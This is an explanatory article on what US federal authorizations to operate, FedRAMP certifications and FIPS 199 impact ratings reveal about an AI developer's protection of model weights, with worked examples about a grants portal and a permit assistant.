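# What a Federal Authorization to Operate Says About a Vendor's Security, and What It Leaves Out

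## What is an authorization to operate?

An authorization to operate (ATO) is a signed decision by a senior official of a US federal agency to let an information system run and to accept, on the agency's behalf, the risk of running it. Federal systems need one before they go into service, whether they are payroll databases, public websites or commercial cloud services that hold agency data. When many agencies want the same cloud service, a government-wide program called FedRAMP assesses it once so that each agency can use the results in its own decision.

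This matters for AI because of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them can cost a developer enormous sums, but they are stored as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without paying to train it. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and the thief can run it without the developer's monitoring, account bans and filters, which operate on the developer's servers. The thief can also use further training to remove refusals that the developer trained into the model.

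Customers, legislators and researchers have reason to ask a developer to show that its weights are safe. Outsiders can rarely inspect the developer's security, and a federal authorization looks like a convenient substitute because the government has apparently examined the company and approved it. The value of that substitute depends on what the government examined and what its approval meant.

### The law and the circular

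The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) requires agencies to secure federal systems. The U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities* section requires the head of each agency to provide protections "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that unauthorized access, disclosure, modification or destruction would cause. The law's stated purpose is to make security controls effective over the resources that "support Federal operations and assets".

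The detailed rules are in OMB's *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), better known as Circular A-130. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that sets management policy for the agencies. The circular spells out that FISMA covers information a contractor holds for an agency and systems a contractor operates for it, including outsourced and cloud services. That is how a private company's servers come under a federal security law at all: they hold federal information or do federal work. (National security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons, follow separate policies.)

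A-130 requires each agency to name senior officials who authorize systems, and to complete an initial authorization before a system goes live. The Federal Register (2016) notice of the circular's revision described a shift from treating security requirements as "compliance exercises" to running a continuous program based on risk. The official still considers compliance, but the decision is a judgment that the risk is tolerable, and two competent agencies can judge differently. OMB notes that agencies applying the same federal guidelines can arrive at different solutions that are "equally acceptable and compliant".

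### The Risk Management Framework

Those guidelines come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes security standards for civilian agencies. A-130 obliges agencies to use the procedure in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, whose current revision dates from December 2018. It has seven steps. Suppose an agency is building a portal through which small towns apply for grants:

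1. **Prepare.** The agency assigns roles, decides how much risk it will tolerate and settles which components count as part of the portal.
2. **Categorize.** Staff estimate how much harm would follow if the portal's information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable, and rate the system low, moderate or high impact.
3. **Select.** They take the standard set of controls for that rating and tailor it to the portal. A control is a single safeguard, such as encryption or logging.
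4. **Implement.** Engineers put the controls in place and record how each one works in this particular system.
5. **Assess.** Assessors check whether the controls are in place correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired result.
6. **Authorize.** The official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
7. **Monitor.** The agency keeps testing controls, records changes to the portal and its surroundings, and reports on its condition.

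Agencies usually follow the steps in order the first time, but they may have to return to any step if the system or the threats against it change.

The official also has a role before the sixth step. At the end of the third step, the official reviews the plan that lists the chosen controls and, by approving it, agrees to that set. So the assessors later test against a list the official has already accepted.

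NIST calls the framework "technology neutral." Cloud services, weapons systems and mobile phones all go through the same seven steps, though their controls differ. An AI service gets no special procedure either, so whoever categorizes the system or chooses its controls has to notice if it needs unusual protection.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

NIST's glossary takes its main definition of *authorization to operate* from A-130. Nearly every phrase in that definition limits what an outsider can infer from an ATO.

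An authorization is an "official management decision". OMB wants authorizing officials who either oversee the system's budget or are responsible for the mission it supports, and who are senior enough to understand and accept the risk. These officials have programs to deliver, and NIST describes balancing security and privacy against mission and business needs as "paramount" to an acceptable decision. An official who signs because the agency badly needs the system is therefore following the framework.

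The decision comes from "a senior Federal official or officials". Only government personnel can fill the role, which rules out the vendor, the testing firm and any consultant. NIST's *authorizing official* entry describes the role as having the authority to "assume responsibility for" the system's operation. A deputy can do almost all of the preparatory work but cannot accept the risk (NIST, 2021). The system's owner cannot also be its authorizing official, because of the conflict of interest. The plural "officials" allows for joint authorizations, in which several officials, sometimes from different agencies, accept the risk together.

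The authorizing official's responsibility is personal and does not pass automatically to a successor. Under OMB policy, the new official reads the existing decision and its supporting documents and, if willing to accept the documented risk, signs a new decision. A successor who won't accept the risk can start a reauthorization or set new terms, but cannot extend the original end date.

An official who signs an ATO decides to "explicitly accept the risk" of operating the system. A-130 defines risk as a measure of how much a possible event threatens someone, typically based on how much harm the event would do and how likely it is. The official has looked at a description of the system's weaknesses and agreed to answer for running it anyway, so the signature does not mean that the system is completely secure.

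The definition covers risk to the agency's operations (including its mission and public image), its assets, individuals, other organizations and the Nation. It doesn't name a vendor's own property, but an official could still consider the theft of a powerful model, because the vendor is an "other organization" and the theft might well harm the Nation. The definition just contains no instruction to do so. An older definition from the federal standard FIPS 200, which NIST keeps in its glossary, lists only the agency's operations, its assets and individuals.

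According to the last phrase, the decision is based on the implementation of "an agreed-upon set of security and privacy controls". These are the controls in the approved plan, and they apply within what A-130 calls the authorization boundary, which includes all the components of the system to be authorized. The boundary excludes connected systems that have their own authorizations, and OMB gives agencies "significant flexibility" in deciding where to draw it. An ATO therefore covers one system with one set of controls, so an ATO for a company's product does not cover the company as a whole.

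### What the official reads

The official receives the evidence in an authorization package. NIST lists its main contents as security and privacy plans, assessment reports, and a plan of action and milestones. The package often includes an executive summary.

The security plan describes the system's requirements and the controls meant to satisfy them. A-130's definition covers controls "in place or planned", so a control listed in the plan may not exist yet. In June 2026 NIST replaced its guidance on writing these documents, and its bulletin *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans* describes three connected plans for security, privacy and risks from suppliers.

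The assessment report gives the assessors' findings from checking the system against the plan, including the controls that fell short. When assessors retest a problem that engineers have fixed, they add the new finding and keep the original result, so the official can see both what was wrong and what the owner has since repaired.

The plan of action and milestones lists unresolved weaknesses and what the system's owner intends to do about them. NIST acknowledges that a system may have more vulnerabilities than the available resources can realistically address, and in that case wants them listed in order of priority. The plan need not include every known flaw. OMB uses it to track weaknesses "not associated with accepted risks", so a flaw whose risk the agency has accepted may appear only in the assessment report, where NIST requires it to stay on record.

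Besides the package, the official considers input from the agency's security and privacy officers, how critical the mission is, which other systems depend on this one, and how much risk the agency as a whole is willing to accept. When an outside company supplies the controls, the agency must make sure the company provides enough information to support the decision.

NIST tells agencies to mark and protect authorization packages because they describe vulnerabilities and failed controls, so little of this information becomes public. Someone outside government who learns that a vendor's service has an ATO usually can't see the evidence or reasoning behind the decision.

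### The possible decisions

NIST recognizes four kinds of decision: an authorization to operate, an authorization to use, a common control authorization and a denial.

An authorization to operate always comes with terms. Unless the system is under continuous review, these include an end date, which the official can move at any time if the system's condition becomes more worrying. The terms can also restrict how the agency runs the system, for example by limiting users or hours, requiring heavier logging, or switching off some functions. NIST treats such conditions as part of the authorization, so a "conditional ATO" is not a separate, lesser grade, though people sometimes speak of it as one. NIST doesn't recognize an interim ATO either. An official who wants to test a system in live conditions before every control is in place can grant an ordinary ATO that lasts just long enough to finish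 the tests.

Some systems have authorizations with no end date because they are under "ongoing authorization". The official reviews new monitoring data at set intervals, or after a triggering event such as a breach, and decides each time whether to keep accepting the risk. To qualify, a system needs an initial authorization based on a full review, and the agency needs a monitoring program strong enough to support these repeated decisions.

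An authorization to use lets one agency rely on another's work. Say a second agency wants to use the grants portal for its own program. Its official reads the first agency's package and considers how old the results are, whether the second agency would run the portal in a different environment, and how sensitive its own data is. If the package is inadequate, the second agency can ask for more information or extra controls, or add controls of its own. The official then accepts the risk of using the portal "with respect to the customer's information", meaning the second agency's data. This is narrower than the risk of operating the portal, which the first agency accepted. The second official still carries the same responsibility as one who issues an ATO, but may authorize use without any new testing.

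A common control authorization covers safeguards that several systems share. If forty systems sit in one data center, an official authorizes the guards, locks and badge readers once, instead of having them examined separately for each system. Each system's owner then inherits those controls. An official deciding whether to authorize one of the systems still takes the inherited risk into account.

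An official denies authorization after finding that the risk is unacceptable and that no immediate step would reduce it enough. A new system then cannot begin operating, and one already in service must stop. An official can also rescind an authorization, for instance when the owner breaks its terms or lets the monitoring lapse. NIST says an unacceptable increase in risk is also sufficient reason to rescind.

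NIST writes that failure to receive an authorization means there are "significant deficiencies in the controls", but it never says that receiving one means there are none. A denial is therefore strong evidence of bad security, while an approved system can still have many known problems.

### Residual risk

The known problems an official accepts are part of the residual risk, the risk left after everyone has done what they are going to do to reduce it. NIST treats some residual risk as unavoidable. The current definition of an ATO uses only the phrase "the risk", but an older wording in NIST's *approval to operate* entry has the official accept "the residual risk", which is perhaps clearer.

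Suppose the assessors find that the grants portal's reporting tool depends on outdated software with a known flaw. Anyone who can reach the tool over the network could use the flaw to read every application in the database. A replacement will take six months, but the towns need their grants this spring.

The agency adds a compensating control, a safeguard used in place of one it cannot yet provide. It cuts the reporting tool off from the internet so that only twelve named employees can reach it, and has someone review the access logs daily. The assessors confirm that the restriction works. Their original finding stays in the report, and the agency adds the replacement, with a date, to the plan of action.

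An attacker who takes over one of the twelve accounts could still exploit the flaw and read the applications, perhaps hours before anyone looks at the logs. That possibility is the residual risk. The official weighs it against the harm of delaying the grants, decides that the agency can accept it, and signs a seven-month authorization on the condition that the restriction and the daily reviews continue.

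The process worked about as NIST intends, and the agency probably made a sensible choice. But the portal is now an authorized federal system with a serious, documented vulnerability, and the public can't tell from the word "authorized" that it differs from a system with no open findings.

The official also judges risk from the agency's point of view, which here meant considering the harm from delayed grants and leaked applications. If the same flaw had exposed something that mattered to the software's supplier but not to the agency, the official would have had much less reason to delay signing.

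### Certification and accreditation

Federal documents used to divide the process into "certification", which meant testing the controls, and "accreditation", which meant a manager's decision to accept the risk in light of the tests. NIST still lists "Certification and Accreditation" as a synonym for approval to operate, and an older definition of the authorizing official equates the role with an "Accreditation Authority". In today's framework, testing the controls falls under the Assess step and accepting the risk falls under the Authorize step.

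The old terms can mislead readers who take them in their everyday sense. Accrediting a college or a laboratory means vouching for its quality, but in the federal sense, accrediting a system meant something closer to taking responsibility for it. Under one of the older definitions reproduced in NIST's glossary, by accrediting a system "a manager accepts the associated risk", and the decision must be based on a review of the controls.

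Still, test results are direct evidence of whether the tested safeguards work, while the signature shows only that an official with a mission to run thought the results good enough for that mission. The same file can contain a bad test result and a signature, as the grants portal's does. When a company announces that a service is "certified", "accredited" or "authorized", it helps to find out whether the word refers to the testing or to the acceptance of risk. This question has become relevant again since 2026, because FedRAMP now uses "certification" for its own finding about a cloud service, while each agency still decides whether to accept the risk.

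## How does a FedRAMP certification differ from an agency's authorization?

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, exists so that agencies don't each have to assess the same cloud service from scratch. If they did, the provider would answer the same questions for every agency, and the government would pay for much the same work each time. Instead, an outside firm normally assesses the service once, FedRAMP certifies that the service has completed the process, and agencies reuse the results. Each agency still decides for itself whether to issue an ATO.

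In *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, Shalanda Young (2024), then OMB's director, traced the program to a memorandum that the Federal Chief Information Officer issued in December 2011. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, which housed it in the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing. Young's memorandum, usually called M-24-15, replaced the 2011 one and remains the governing policy. By the time it came out, agencies had reused FedRAMP's assessments hundreds of times, across more than 300 services. Unless Congress renews the Act, its provisions lapse in December 2027, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* section.

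FedRAMP covers cloud services that create, collect, process, store or maintain federal information on an agency's behalf. Young described its primary purpose as helping agencies choose services with appropriate safeguards for the information they process. So the program began with a concern about government information held by others, and its assessments still focus on that.

### From assessment to use

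In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, K. Sophie Will (2026) reported at the start of November that the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first Class C certification to comply fully with FedRAMP's new rules. The certification is a type called 20x, which measures security outcomes through "Key Security Indicators", while the older type, Rev5, relies more on written descriptions of controls.

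A provider in Perplexity's position first lists its service on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the program's public catalogue. It then assembles a package that describes the service and records how it meets each requirement. For Class C, FedRAMP (2026) requires that a recognized outside firm has completed an assessment within the previous three months and that the provider has checked the package against the current state of the service within the previous seven days. Under 20x, the provider also needs at least two automated checks on every indicator. FedRAMP then reviews the application and decides whether to certify the service.

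FedRAMP (2026) requires agencies to complete an ATO for any federal system that uses a certified service. Perplexity announced that its certification allows GSA and the Department of Agriculture to use its enterprise product, but strictly speaking, the certification alone doesn't allow this. The requirement applies to GSA even though FedRAMP is part of GSA.

Suppose GSA wants its staff to use Perplexity's service to research published prices, and Agriculture wants to use it to summarize farmers' loan applications. Under FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*, Agriculture's staff start with the loan system. They define the use, rate the system's impact and choose the controls it needs before comparing certified services. They then check whether Perplexity's service can work with the department's logins, send records to the department's monitoring tools and let administrators switch off unapproved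 features. After configuring the service, they test the controls they are responsible for and reuse the package for evidence about Perplexity's. They also explain the remaining risk to the authorizing official.

GSA's official could reasonably approve the service for price research while Agriculture's official, reading the same package, keeps loan applications out of it or insists on extra safeguards. The two decisions would be consistent because the officials are judging different risks. The U.S. Code requires both agencies to send GSA a copy of any ATO letter they issue based on the certification.

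FedRAMP tells agencies, "Do not simply ATO a cloud service offering itself!" The ATO is for the agency's system (here the loan system), which includes the cloud service as one component. A vendor that announces an "ATO from Agriculture" usually means that Agriculture has authorized one of its own systems that uses the vendor's product.

FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* treats most commercial cloud services as outside the laws for federal information systems, unless the government built the service or the provider runs it on the government's behalf under an explicit contract. This gives the laws a narrower scope than Circular A-130's language about cloud services might suggest. Under this reading, the security laws mostly bind the agency and apply to the provider only indirectly.

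### Why FedRAMP changed its terms

Until 2026 FedRAMP called its own finding a "FedRAMP authorization". It changed the labels in its Marketplace on May 4, and on June 24 it released the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which use the new terms throughout (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that "far too many people" inside and outside government took the old term to mean that the government as a whole had accepted the risk of using a service. FedRAMP attributed the confusion to its own habit of applying terms meant for government systems to commercial services.

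The replacement word, "certification", comes from the Act's definitions, which FedRAMP reproduces. They define a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a cloud product or service has "completed a FedRAMP authorization process". The head of GSA determines whether it has, and has delegated that authority to the FedRAMP Director. The definition also covers a "provisional" authorization, a form from the program's earlier structure. The Act adopts Circular A-130's meaning of "authorization to operate". The two terms therefore had separate definitions in the Act from the start, though the shared word "authorization" made a FedRAMP authorization look like a larger version of an agency's.

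A FedRAMP certification shows only that a service has completed a process, so how much it tells a customer depends on how demanding that process was. FedRAMP says it does not determine whether a provider is "secure enough" for government use. It also has little power over providers. It signs no contracts with them, and if they refuse its request to correct a problem, its only penalty is to revoke the certification.

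The new rules changed the paperwork as well as the name. Providers now submit a record of their security decisions instead of a system security plan. FedRAMP also replaced providers' plans of action and milestones with a list of accepted weaknesses. FedRAMP said the plans had mostly served to accept weaknesses for long periods. Agencies still keep such plans for the problems they are responsible for.

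### The presumption of adequacy

M-24-15 states that a FedRAMP authorization "is not an endorsement", but the U.S. Code requires agencies to presume that the assessment in a FedRAMP package is adequate for use in their own ATOs. The memo limited this presumption to agency decisions at or below the impact level of the FedRAMP authorization, and only as long as the provider kept meeting its ongoing requirements.

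The law presumes only that the evidence is adequate. An official can accept a test report as adequate and still conclude that the risks it describes are too great for loan applications. M-24-15 is worded a little more loosely than the statute. It calls the service's "security posture" presumptively adequate for federal use, which sounds more like a judgment of the service itself. But the narrower reading, that the presumption covers only the evidence, fits the rest of the memorandum better, because the memorandum leaves each agency's responsibilities under FISMA intact and requires, in a footnote, that agency officials issue their own authorization when they reuse a package.

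An agency can overcome the presumption by determining that it has a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the package, or by finding the package "wholly or substantially deficient" for authorizing the service. Young's example of such a need is an agency whose use of the service brings specific legal requirements. An agency that does additional work and issues a new authorization must record why it found the old package deficient and must inform FedRAMP.

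The 2026 FedRAMP rules bar an agency from requiring information beyond what FedRAMP requires unless the agency's head, or an authorized delegate, determines that there is a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Officials may still ask clarifying or general questions about the package. The restriction makes sense because without it, the twenty agencies would soon go back to sending their own questionnaires.

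It also makes it harder for agencies to look into matters the package leaves out. Suppose an official reads an AI developer's package and finds nothing about who can copy the model weights. The official can ask, but can insist on an answer only if the agency's leadership finds a demonstrable need, and the leadership may well regard the weights as the developer's problem.

### Who signs

A service can reach certification by two paths. On the agency path, an agency sponsors the service, reviews it under FedRAMP's rules, and has its own authorizing official sign an ATO. FedRAMP then checks that the package is complete and certifies the service. After that, FedRAMP says, the sponsor "becomes just another customer". On the program path, the provider applies directly to FedRAMP and needs no sponsor, and under M-24-15 the FedRAMP Director signs.

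Which path a service can use depends partly on the certification it seeks. Services seeking 20x certification in Classes A to C use the program path. Under the 2026 rules, Class D, the highest, is available only through an agency.

On the agency path, at least one official accepts the risk of using a service before FedRAMP certifies it, but a newly certified service on the program path may not have any ATOs. Someone reading a vendor's announcement may want to know which path the service took. The Marketplace is less useful than it used to be for checking whether agencies have authorized a service, because in July 2026 FedRAMP stopped publicly showing its figures on how agencies reuse authorizations.

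The rules for the agency path still require the sponsor to complete an ATO "for the cloud service offering", although FedRAMP elsewhere tells agencies never to issue a standalone ATO for one. FedRAMP describes the sponsor's ATO as "agency-specific", which suggests that the two rules are compatible because the letter can name the service while the official who signs it accepts only the risk of that agency's use.

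### Two kinds of acceptable risk

FedRAMP says it cannot "accept any risk on behalf of the federal government or federal agencies", but one sentence in M-24-15 seems to contradict this. Young wrote that agency officials determine acceptable risk for their own agencies, while the FedRAMP Director "determines acceptable risk" for the authorizations that carry FedRAMP's name. The memorandum also allows FedRAMP to justify accepting a given level of security risk to reduce the burden on providers or streamline the process.

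The statements are compatible because the Director and the agency official decide different things. The Director decides how much weakness a service can have and still hold a FedRAMP certification. The official decides whether to expose the agency's information and mission to that weakness, and is accountable for that decision. The Director's role is like that of a university that sets the pass mark for a degree but leaves hiring decisions to employers.

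For example, FedRAMP now expects encryption that meets the federal standard FIPS 140 only for sensitive data, and it no longer assumes that all the data agencies put into a service is sensitive. A service can therefore be certified while some agency data lacks that protection. The provider must document where it uses such encryption, and each agency must work out whether this suits its own plans. Even if FedRAMP has certified the service, Agriculture must still decide for itself whether to accept the risk that someone will read the loan applications.

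The division is probably less clean in practice. Agencies must presume the assessment adequate, and they need a formal finding before they can demand more. The Director's threshold therefore shapes much of the risk that agencies take, even though the Director formally accepts none of it. Some of this influence is unavoidable when many organizations rely on one body's assessment of a service.

### The four classes

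FedRAMP used to label services Low, Moderate or High, after the impact levels that agencies give their own systems. It now assigns certification classes from A to D. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* matches B, C and D to the old Low, Moderate and High, with A as a new entry class. FedRAMP says only that the classes "loosely align" with the baselines for those levels, and its guidance to agencies describes the uses for which it presumes each class adequate:

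| Class | Rough old equivalent | Presumed adequate for |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Pilots, testing and uses with very low or negligible risk |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems, and some moderate- or high-impact systems with compensating controls |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high-impact systems with compensating controls |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level |

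Class A requires much less of a provider than the other classes. A provider can qualify with a recent SOC 2 Type II report, a common private-sector audit of a company's controls, and FedRAMP's own independent assessment is optional when the provider applies. Agencies should not authorize use of a Class A service for more than twelve months unless the provider is seeking a higher class.

A FedRAMP class reflects assurance, meaning the amount, frequency and quality of the information a provider supplies about its service. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the classes as representing "the level of security to be provided", but FedRAMP explicitly rejects that interpretation. According to FedRAMP, many services with "world-class security programs" are willing to invest only in Class A or B, which keeps their government prices in line with their commercial ones.

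FedRAMP allows agencies to use the class as a quick gauge of how much a provider has invested in security capabilities, so a higher class is some evidence of effort. But it is weak evidence for comparing two companies' security. In early November 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT held a Class C certification from the 20x pilot and Google's Gemini for Government held a Class B one, while Anthropic had a product in the early stages of the process, according to Will. These differences don't establish that OpenAI's defenses are better than Google's, or that Anthropic's are worse than either.

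The new labels also leave the words low, moderate and high to the agency's own system.

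## Whose losses does the impact level measure?

Agency staff must rate a system low, moderate or high before choosing its controls. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199, 2004) sets the rules for the rating. The standard is mandatory, and FISMA does not let agencies waive it.

The rating considers three ways in which security can fail. Confidentiality fails when someone discloses information without authorization. Integrity fails when someone alters or destroys it without authorization. Availability fails when people can't get at the information, or the system, when they need to. For each of these, staff estimate how much harm the failure would do, and NIST gives them three levels to choose from:

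| Level | Adverse effect | The agency's work | Assets and money | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Primary functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor damage or loss | Minor harm |
| Moderate | Serious | Primary functions continue, significantly less effectively | Significant damage or loss | Significant harm, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | The agency cannot perform at least one primary function | Major damage or loss | Deaths or life-threatening injuries |

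The last three columns give examples, any one of which can justify a level. NIST does not assign dollar amounts to them. Each agency applies the definitions in its own context, so a loss that is minor for the Department of Agriculture could be major for a small commission.

### Whose operations, assets and individuals?

The impact level measures harm to "organizational operations, organizational assets, or individuals". FIPS 199 does not define "organization", but its companion standard, NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), or FIPS 200, defines it as a federal agency or one of its operational elements. By that definition, the organization is the agency rather than the vendor, even though the vendor runs the servers. Radack (2004), introducing FIPS 199 in a NIST bulletin, likewise wrote that it would help agencies protect the information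 and systems that support "their operations and assets".

"Individuals" is a broader term that includes members of the public as well as government employees. Harm to them can include a loss of legally protected privacy, such as when a person's Social Security number leaks from an agency's files.

A vendor's own losses don't count toward the impact level. If thieves ruined an AI company by copying its model, an agency applying these definitions would count the trouble of losing its supplier, but not the billions of dollars the company lost.

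The method could count those billions if someone other than the agency applied it. NIST suggests that private companies in critical infrastructure consider using the standard too. A developer that used it would measure harm to itself instead of to the agency, and would presumably rate the confidentiality of its model weights high, because their theft could cause it a major financial loss.

### The formula

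Staff begin with information types, which are categories such as medical, financial or proprietary information. They write the security category (SC) of each type as three pairs:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

Each impact is low, moderate or high. Confidentiality can also be "not applicable", for information that is already public.

To categorize a whole system, staff give each objective the highest value it has among all the types of information on the system. NIST calls this the high water mark. No objective can be "not applicable" for a system. Even a system that holds only public documents has a confidentiality value of at least low, because its inner workings need some protection.

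FIPS 200 then reduces the three values to one. A system is low-impact if all three values are low, moderate-impact if at least one is moderate and none is high, and high-impact if any is high. The system's level is therefore the highest value that staff have assigned to any objective for any type of information on it.

NIST justifies the second step by pointing out that the objectives depend on one another, so a failure in one usually affects the others. For instance, an intruder who reads an administrator's password can then alter records or shut the system down.

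The level decides which of NIST's three security control baselines, or prescribed sets of controls, the agency starts from.

### A permit assistant

Suppose an agency that issues permits for building on public land buys a commercial AI service and uses it to build an assistant for its staff. Some employees ask the assistant about permits the agency has already published, while the personnel office uses it to find answers in employee records. The model runs on the vendor's servers.

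The agency doesn't have to invent its ratings from nothing. Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, list the kinds of information that federal agencies handle and recommend provisional levels for each, which agencies then review and adjust. (In NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft of a revision, there is a proposed new list of types but no levels yet.)

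Stine and colleagues rate both permit and licensing information and ordinary personnel information, such as pay, benefits and performance reviews, low on all three objectives. The permits here are already public, so the agency can change their confidentiality rating to "not applicable". But the employee records also contain Social Security numbers and dates of birth, which belong to a separate type for personal identity data. That type is rated moderate on all three objectives, partly because criminals could use the data for identity theft.

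| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published permits | Not applicable | Low | Low |
| Pay, benefits and performance | Low | Low | Low |
| Personal identity data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Whole system** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** | **Moderate** |

The assistant is therefore a moderate-impact system. The agency could reasonably argue for lower values in the third row. Stine and colleagues accept that integrity may deserve only a low rating when the data covers only employees, and they base their case for moderate availability on very large databases about the general public. Even if the agency lowered both values, making the system's category {(confidentiality, MODERATE), (integrity, LOW), (availability, LOW)}, the assistant would still be a moderate-impact system, since one moderate value is enough.

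The level changes if the agency changes what it puts into the assistant. Without the employee records, the assistant would be low-impact. If the agency added unpublished construction drawings showing a dam's structural weak points, the confidentiality impact might become high, which would make the whole system high-impact. The model would be the same in all three cases, so its weights would be just as valuable to the same potential thieves.

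### Where would stolen weights enter the calculation?

If an intruder copies the model's weights from the vendor and touches nothing else, the employee records remain confidential, the permits are unaltered, and the assistant still answers questions. The theft may be a disaster for the vendor, but it causes none of the failures the agency rated, because no row in the table describes the weights.

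The theft could still hurt the agency indirectly. By studying the weights, the thief might find inputs that make the assistant reveal employee records. If the vendor trained the model on those records, the thief might also be able to extract some of them from the weights. In both cases the harm is the exposure of personal data, which the third row already rates.

The catalogue that Stine and colleagues compiled dates from 2008 and sorts information by government function, so it has no entry for a supplier's trained model. The agency could add a row for the weights under the catch-all type for information that fits nowhere else, which is provisionally rated low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Agencies are supposed to reassess those levels in light of their own mission, but a permit office's mission barely depends on keeping the weights secret.

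The case for a row is much stronger if the agency holds a copy of the weights, for instance to run the model on its own computers, because the weights are then information in the government's hands. The legal definition of confidentiality includes protecting "proprietary information", and Stine and colleagues expect agencies to generally rate the confidentiality of trade secrets as moderate, noting that the law forbids their unauthorized disclosure. For the permit assistant, even that row would not change the impact level. The rating measures what the agency would suffer from a leak, such as a legal dispute or the loss of a supplier's trust, so it can be moderate even for a file that may have cost its owner a fortune.

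### What "High" means

A high rating means that losing the government's information, or losing the use of it, could do severe or catastrophic harm. It doesn't describe how strong the system's defenses are or which attackers they could stop. NIST tells agencies to combine the security category with information about threats and vulnerabilities when they assess risk, so the category alone doesn't measure risk. RAND's scale for weight security, by contrast, grades a developer by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

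A system can be rated high-impact for reasons other than secrecy. FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant whose control system distributes electricity to a large military installation. The plant's managers decide that it wouldn't matter if outsiders saw the live sensor readings, so they mark confidentiality "not applicable" for that type of information. But false or missing readings could be catastrophic, so they rate integrity and availability high, which makes the whole system high-impact. That rating doesn't come from confidentiality, which is what fails when someone copies model weights.

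High-impact systems have to start from the largest set of controls, and some of those controls probably make theft of any kind harder. Still, a vendor that advertises its service as suitable for high-impact systems is telling customers how much harm the government could suffer if the service failed, and that the vendor has gone through the more demanding process meant for such cases. Until 2026, the label "FedRAMP High" was easy to misread as a grade for security, and the current certification classes are a little harder to misread that way.

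### The objection from risk to the Nation

The argument so far relies on a narrow list of who can be harmed. NIST's definition of an authorization to operate adds "other organizations, and the Nation", so an official can consider the theft of a vendor's model. An authorization may therefore reflect that risk after all.

But those words come from the definition of the authorizing signature, which belongs to the sixth step of the Risk Management Framework. Staff set the impact level in the second step, using the shorter list. NIST never added the longer list to FIPS 199, and it records no version of that standard after the original of February 2004.

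FIPS 199 does contain a broader phrase, requiring agencies to apply its definitions in the context of each organization "and the overall national interest". Someone could combine this with the word "individuals", which isn't limited to people who deal with the agency, and argue that stolen weights might lead to deaths and therefore deserve a high rating. Stine and colleagues offer some support by suggesting that agencies raise the level when a compromise would affect "key national assets". Their examples are places such as dams and nuclear power plants, but an agency might decide that a leading AI model also qualifies.

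This reading is defensible, and an agency could adopt it within the rules. But the agency would first have to treat the weights as information on its own system, and nothing in FIPS 199 or the catalogue directs it to. Outsiders who know only that a system is high-impact can't assume anyone made this argument, because dangerous construction drawings or a critical power supply would produce the same rating.

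The official's signature adds little to the objection, because the official is accepting the risk of operating a particular system. The vendor of the permit assistant keeps the model's weights on its servers whether or not the permit office is a customer, so a thief could steal them just as easily if the official refused to sign. Even an official who worries a great deal about model theft therefore has little reason to let it change the decision. The exception is a service for which the vendor sets up an additional copy of the weights for government use, since the agency's decision would then help create another copy that could be stolen.

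OMB has acknowledged that one agency's rating can miss wider harm. Its memo M-24-15 recommends that agencies consider jointly authorizing heavily used services to manage "availability and other security risks" that no single agency's FIPS 199 rating can account for. An outage that each agency could tolerate alone might be much worse if it hit many at once. But the remedy is to involve more agencies, and OMB seems to have had in mind harm to the government as a whole, not the danger a stolen model would pose to the public.

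### The objection from information the system needs to run

The other objection is that, even if the list of who can be harmed is this short, the model's weights are part of the information on the system. FIPS 199 distinguishes user information, such as the permits and employee records, from system information, such as network routing tables, password files and cryptographic keys. A model file is arguably system information, because the assistant can't run without it. In a footnote, NIST requires agencies to protect system information at a level "commensurate with the most critical or sensitive user information" that the system handles.

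If the weights qualify, the vendor can't leave them out of the security plan as its private business, and an assessor could fairly ask who can copy them. But the user information still determines their level of protection. The permit assistant's weights would get moderate protection because of the Social Security numbers, and the same file would drop to low if the agency removed the employee records.

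This rule makes sense for the kinds of system information NIST lists. A password file matters because it gives access to records, so it needs about as much protection as those records do. But model weights are valuable in themselves, because someone who steals them can run the model on their own computers without opening any employee's file.

It is also unclear whether a model counts as information under FIPS 199. In another footnote, NIST concedes that "system processes", meaning running programs, need protection and that agencies could categorize them too. It leaves them out to keep the method simple, assuming that the information types already capture the worst case. That was reasonable in 2004, because an agency would care far more about losing its payroll data than a copy of its payroll software. With an AI service, the program may be worth vastly more than anything the customer puts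 into it, so the method may well leave out the worst case.

The best evidence for this objection is the end of the power plant example. The managers first rate the control system's confidentiality as low, then raise it to moderate because someone who learned about the system's inner workings could do more damage than the ratings for sensor readings and office paperwork reflect. An agency can therefore raise a rating because of system information, and it could do so for model weights. In the example, though, the managers are worried about damage to the plant's own system. The permit office could likewise raise its rating if it feared that a thief would use the weights to find ways of tricking the assistant, but it would be doing so to protect its employee records.

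## Which parts of an AI company does the assessment cover?

FedRAMP certifies one cloud service at a time, and much of the company may have little to do with that service. An AI developer also has research teams, training computers and other products, all of which may have copies of its model weights. A FedRAMP rule called the minimum assessment scope determines which of these parts of the company the assessors examine.

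### The scope rule

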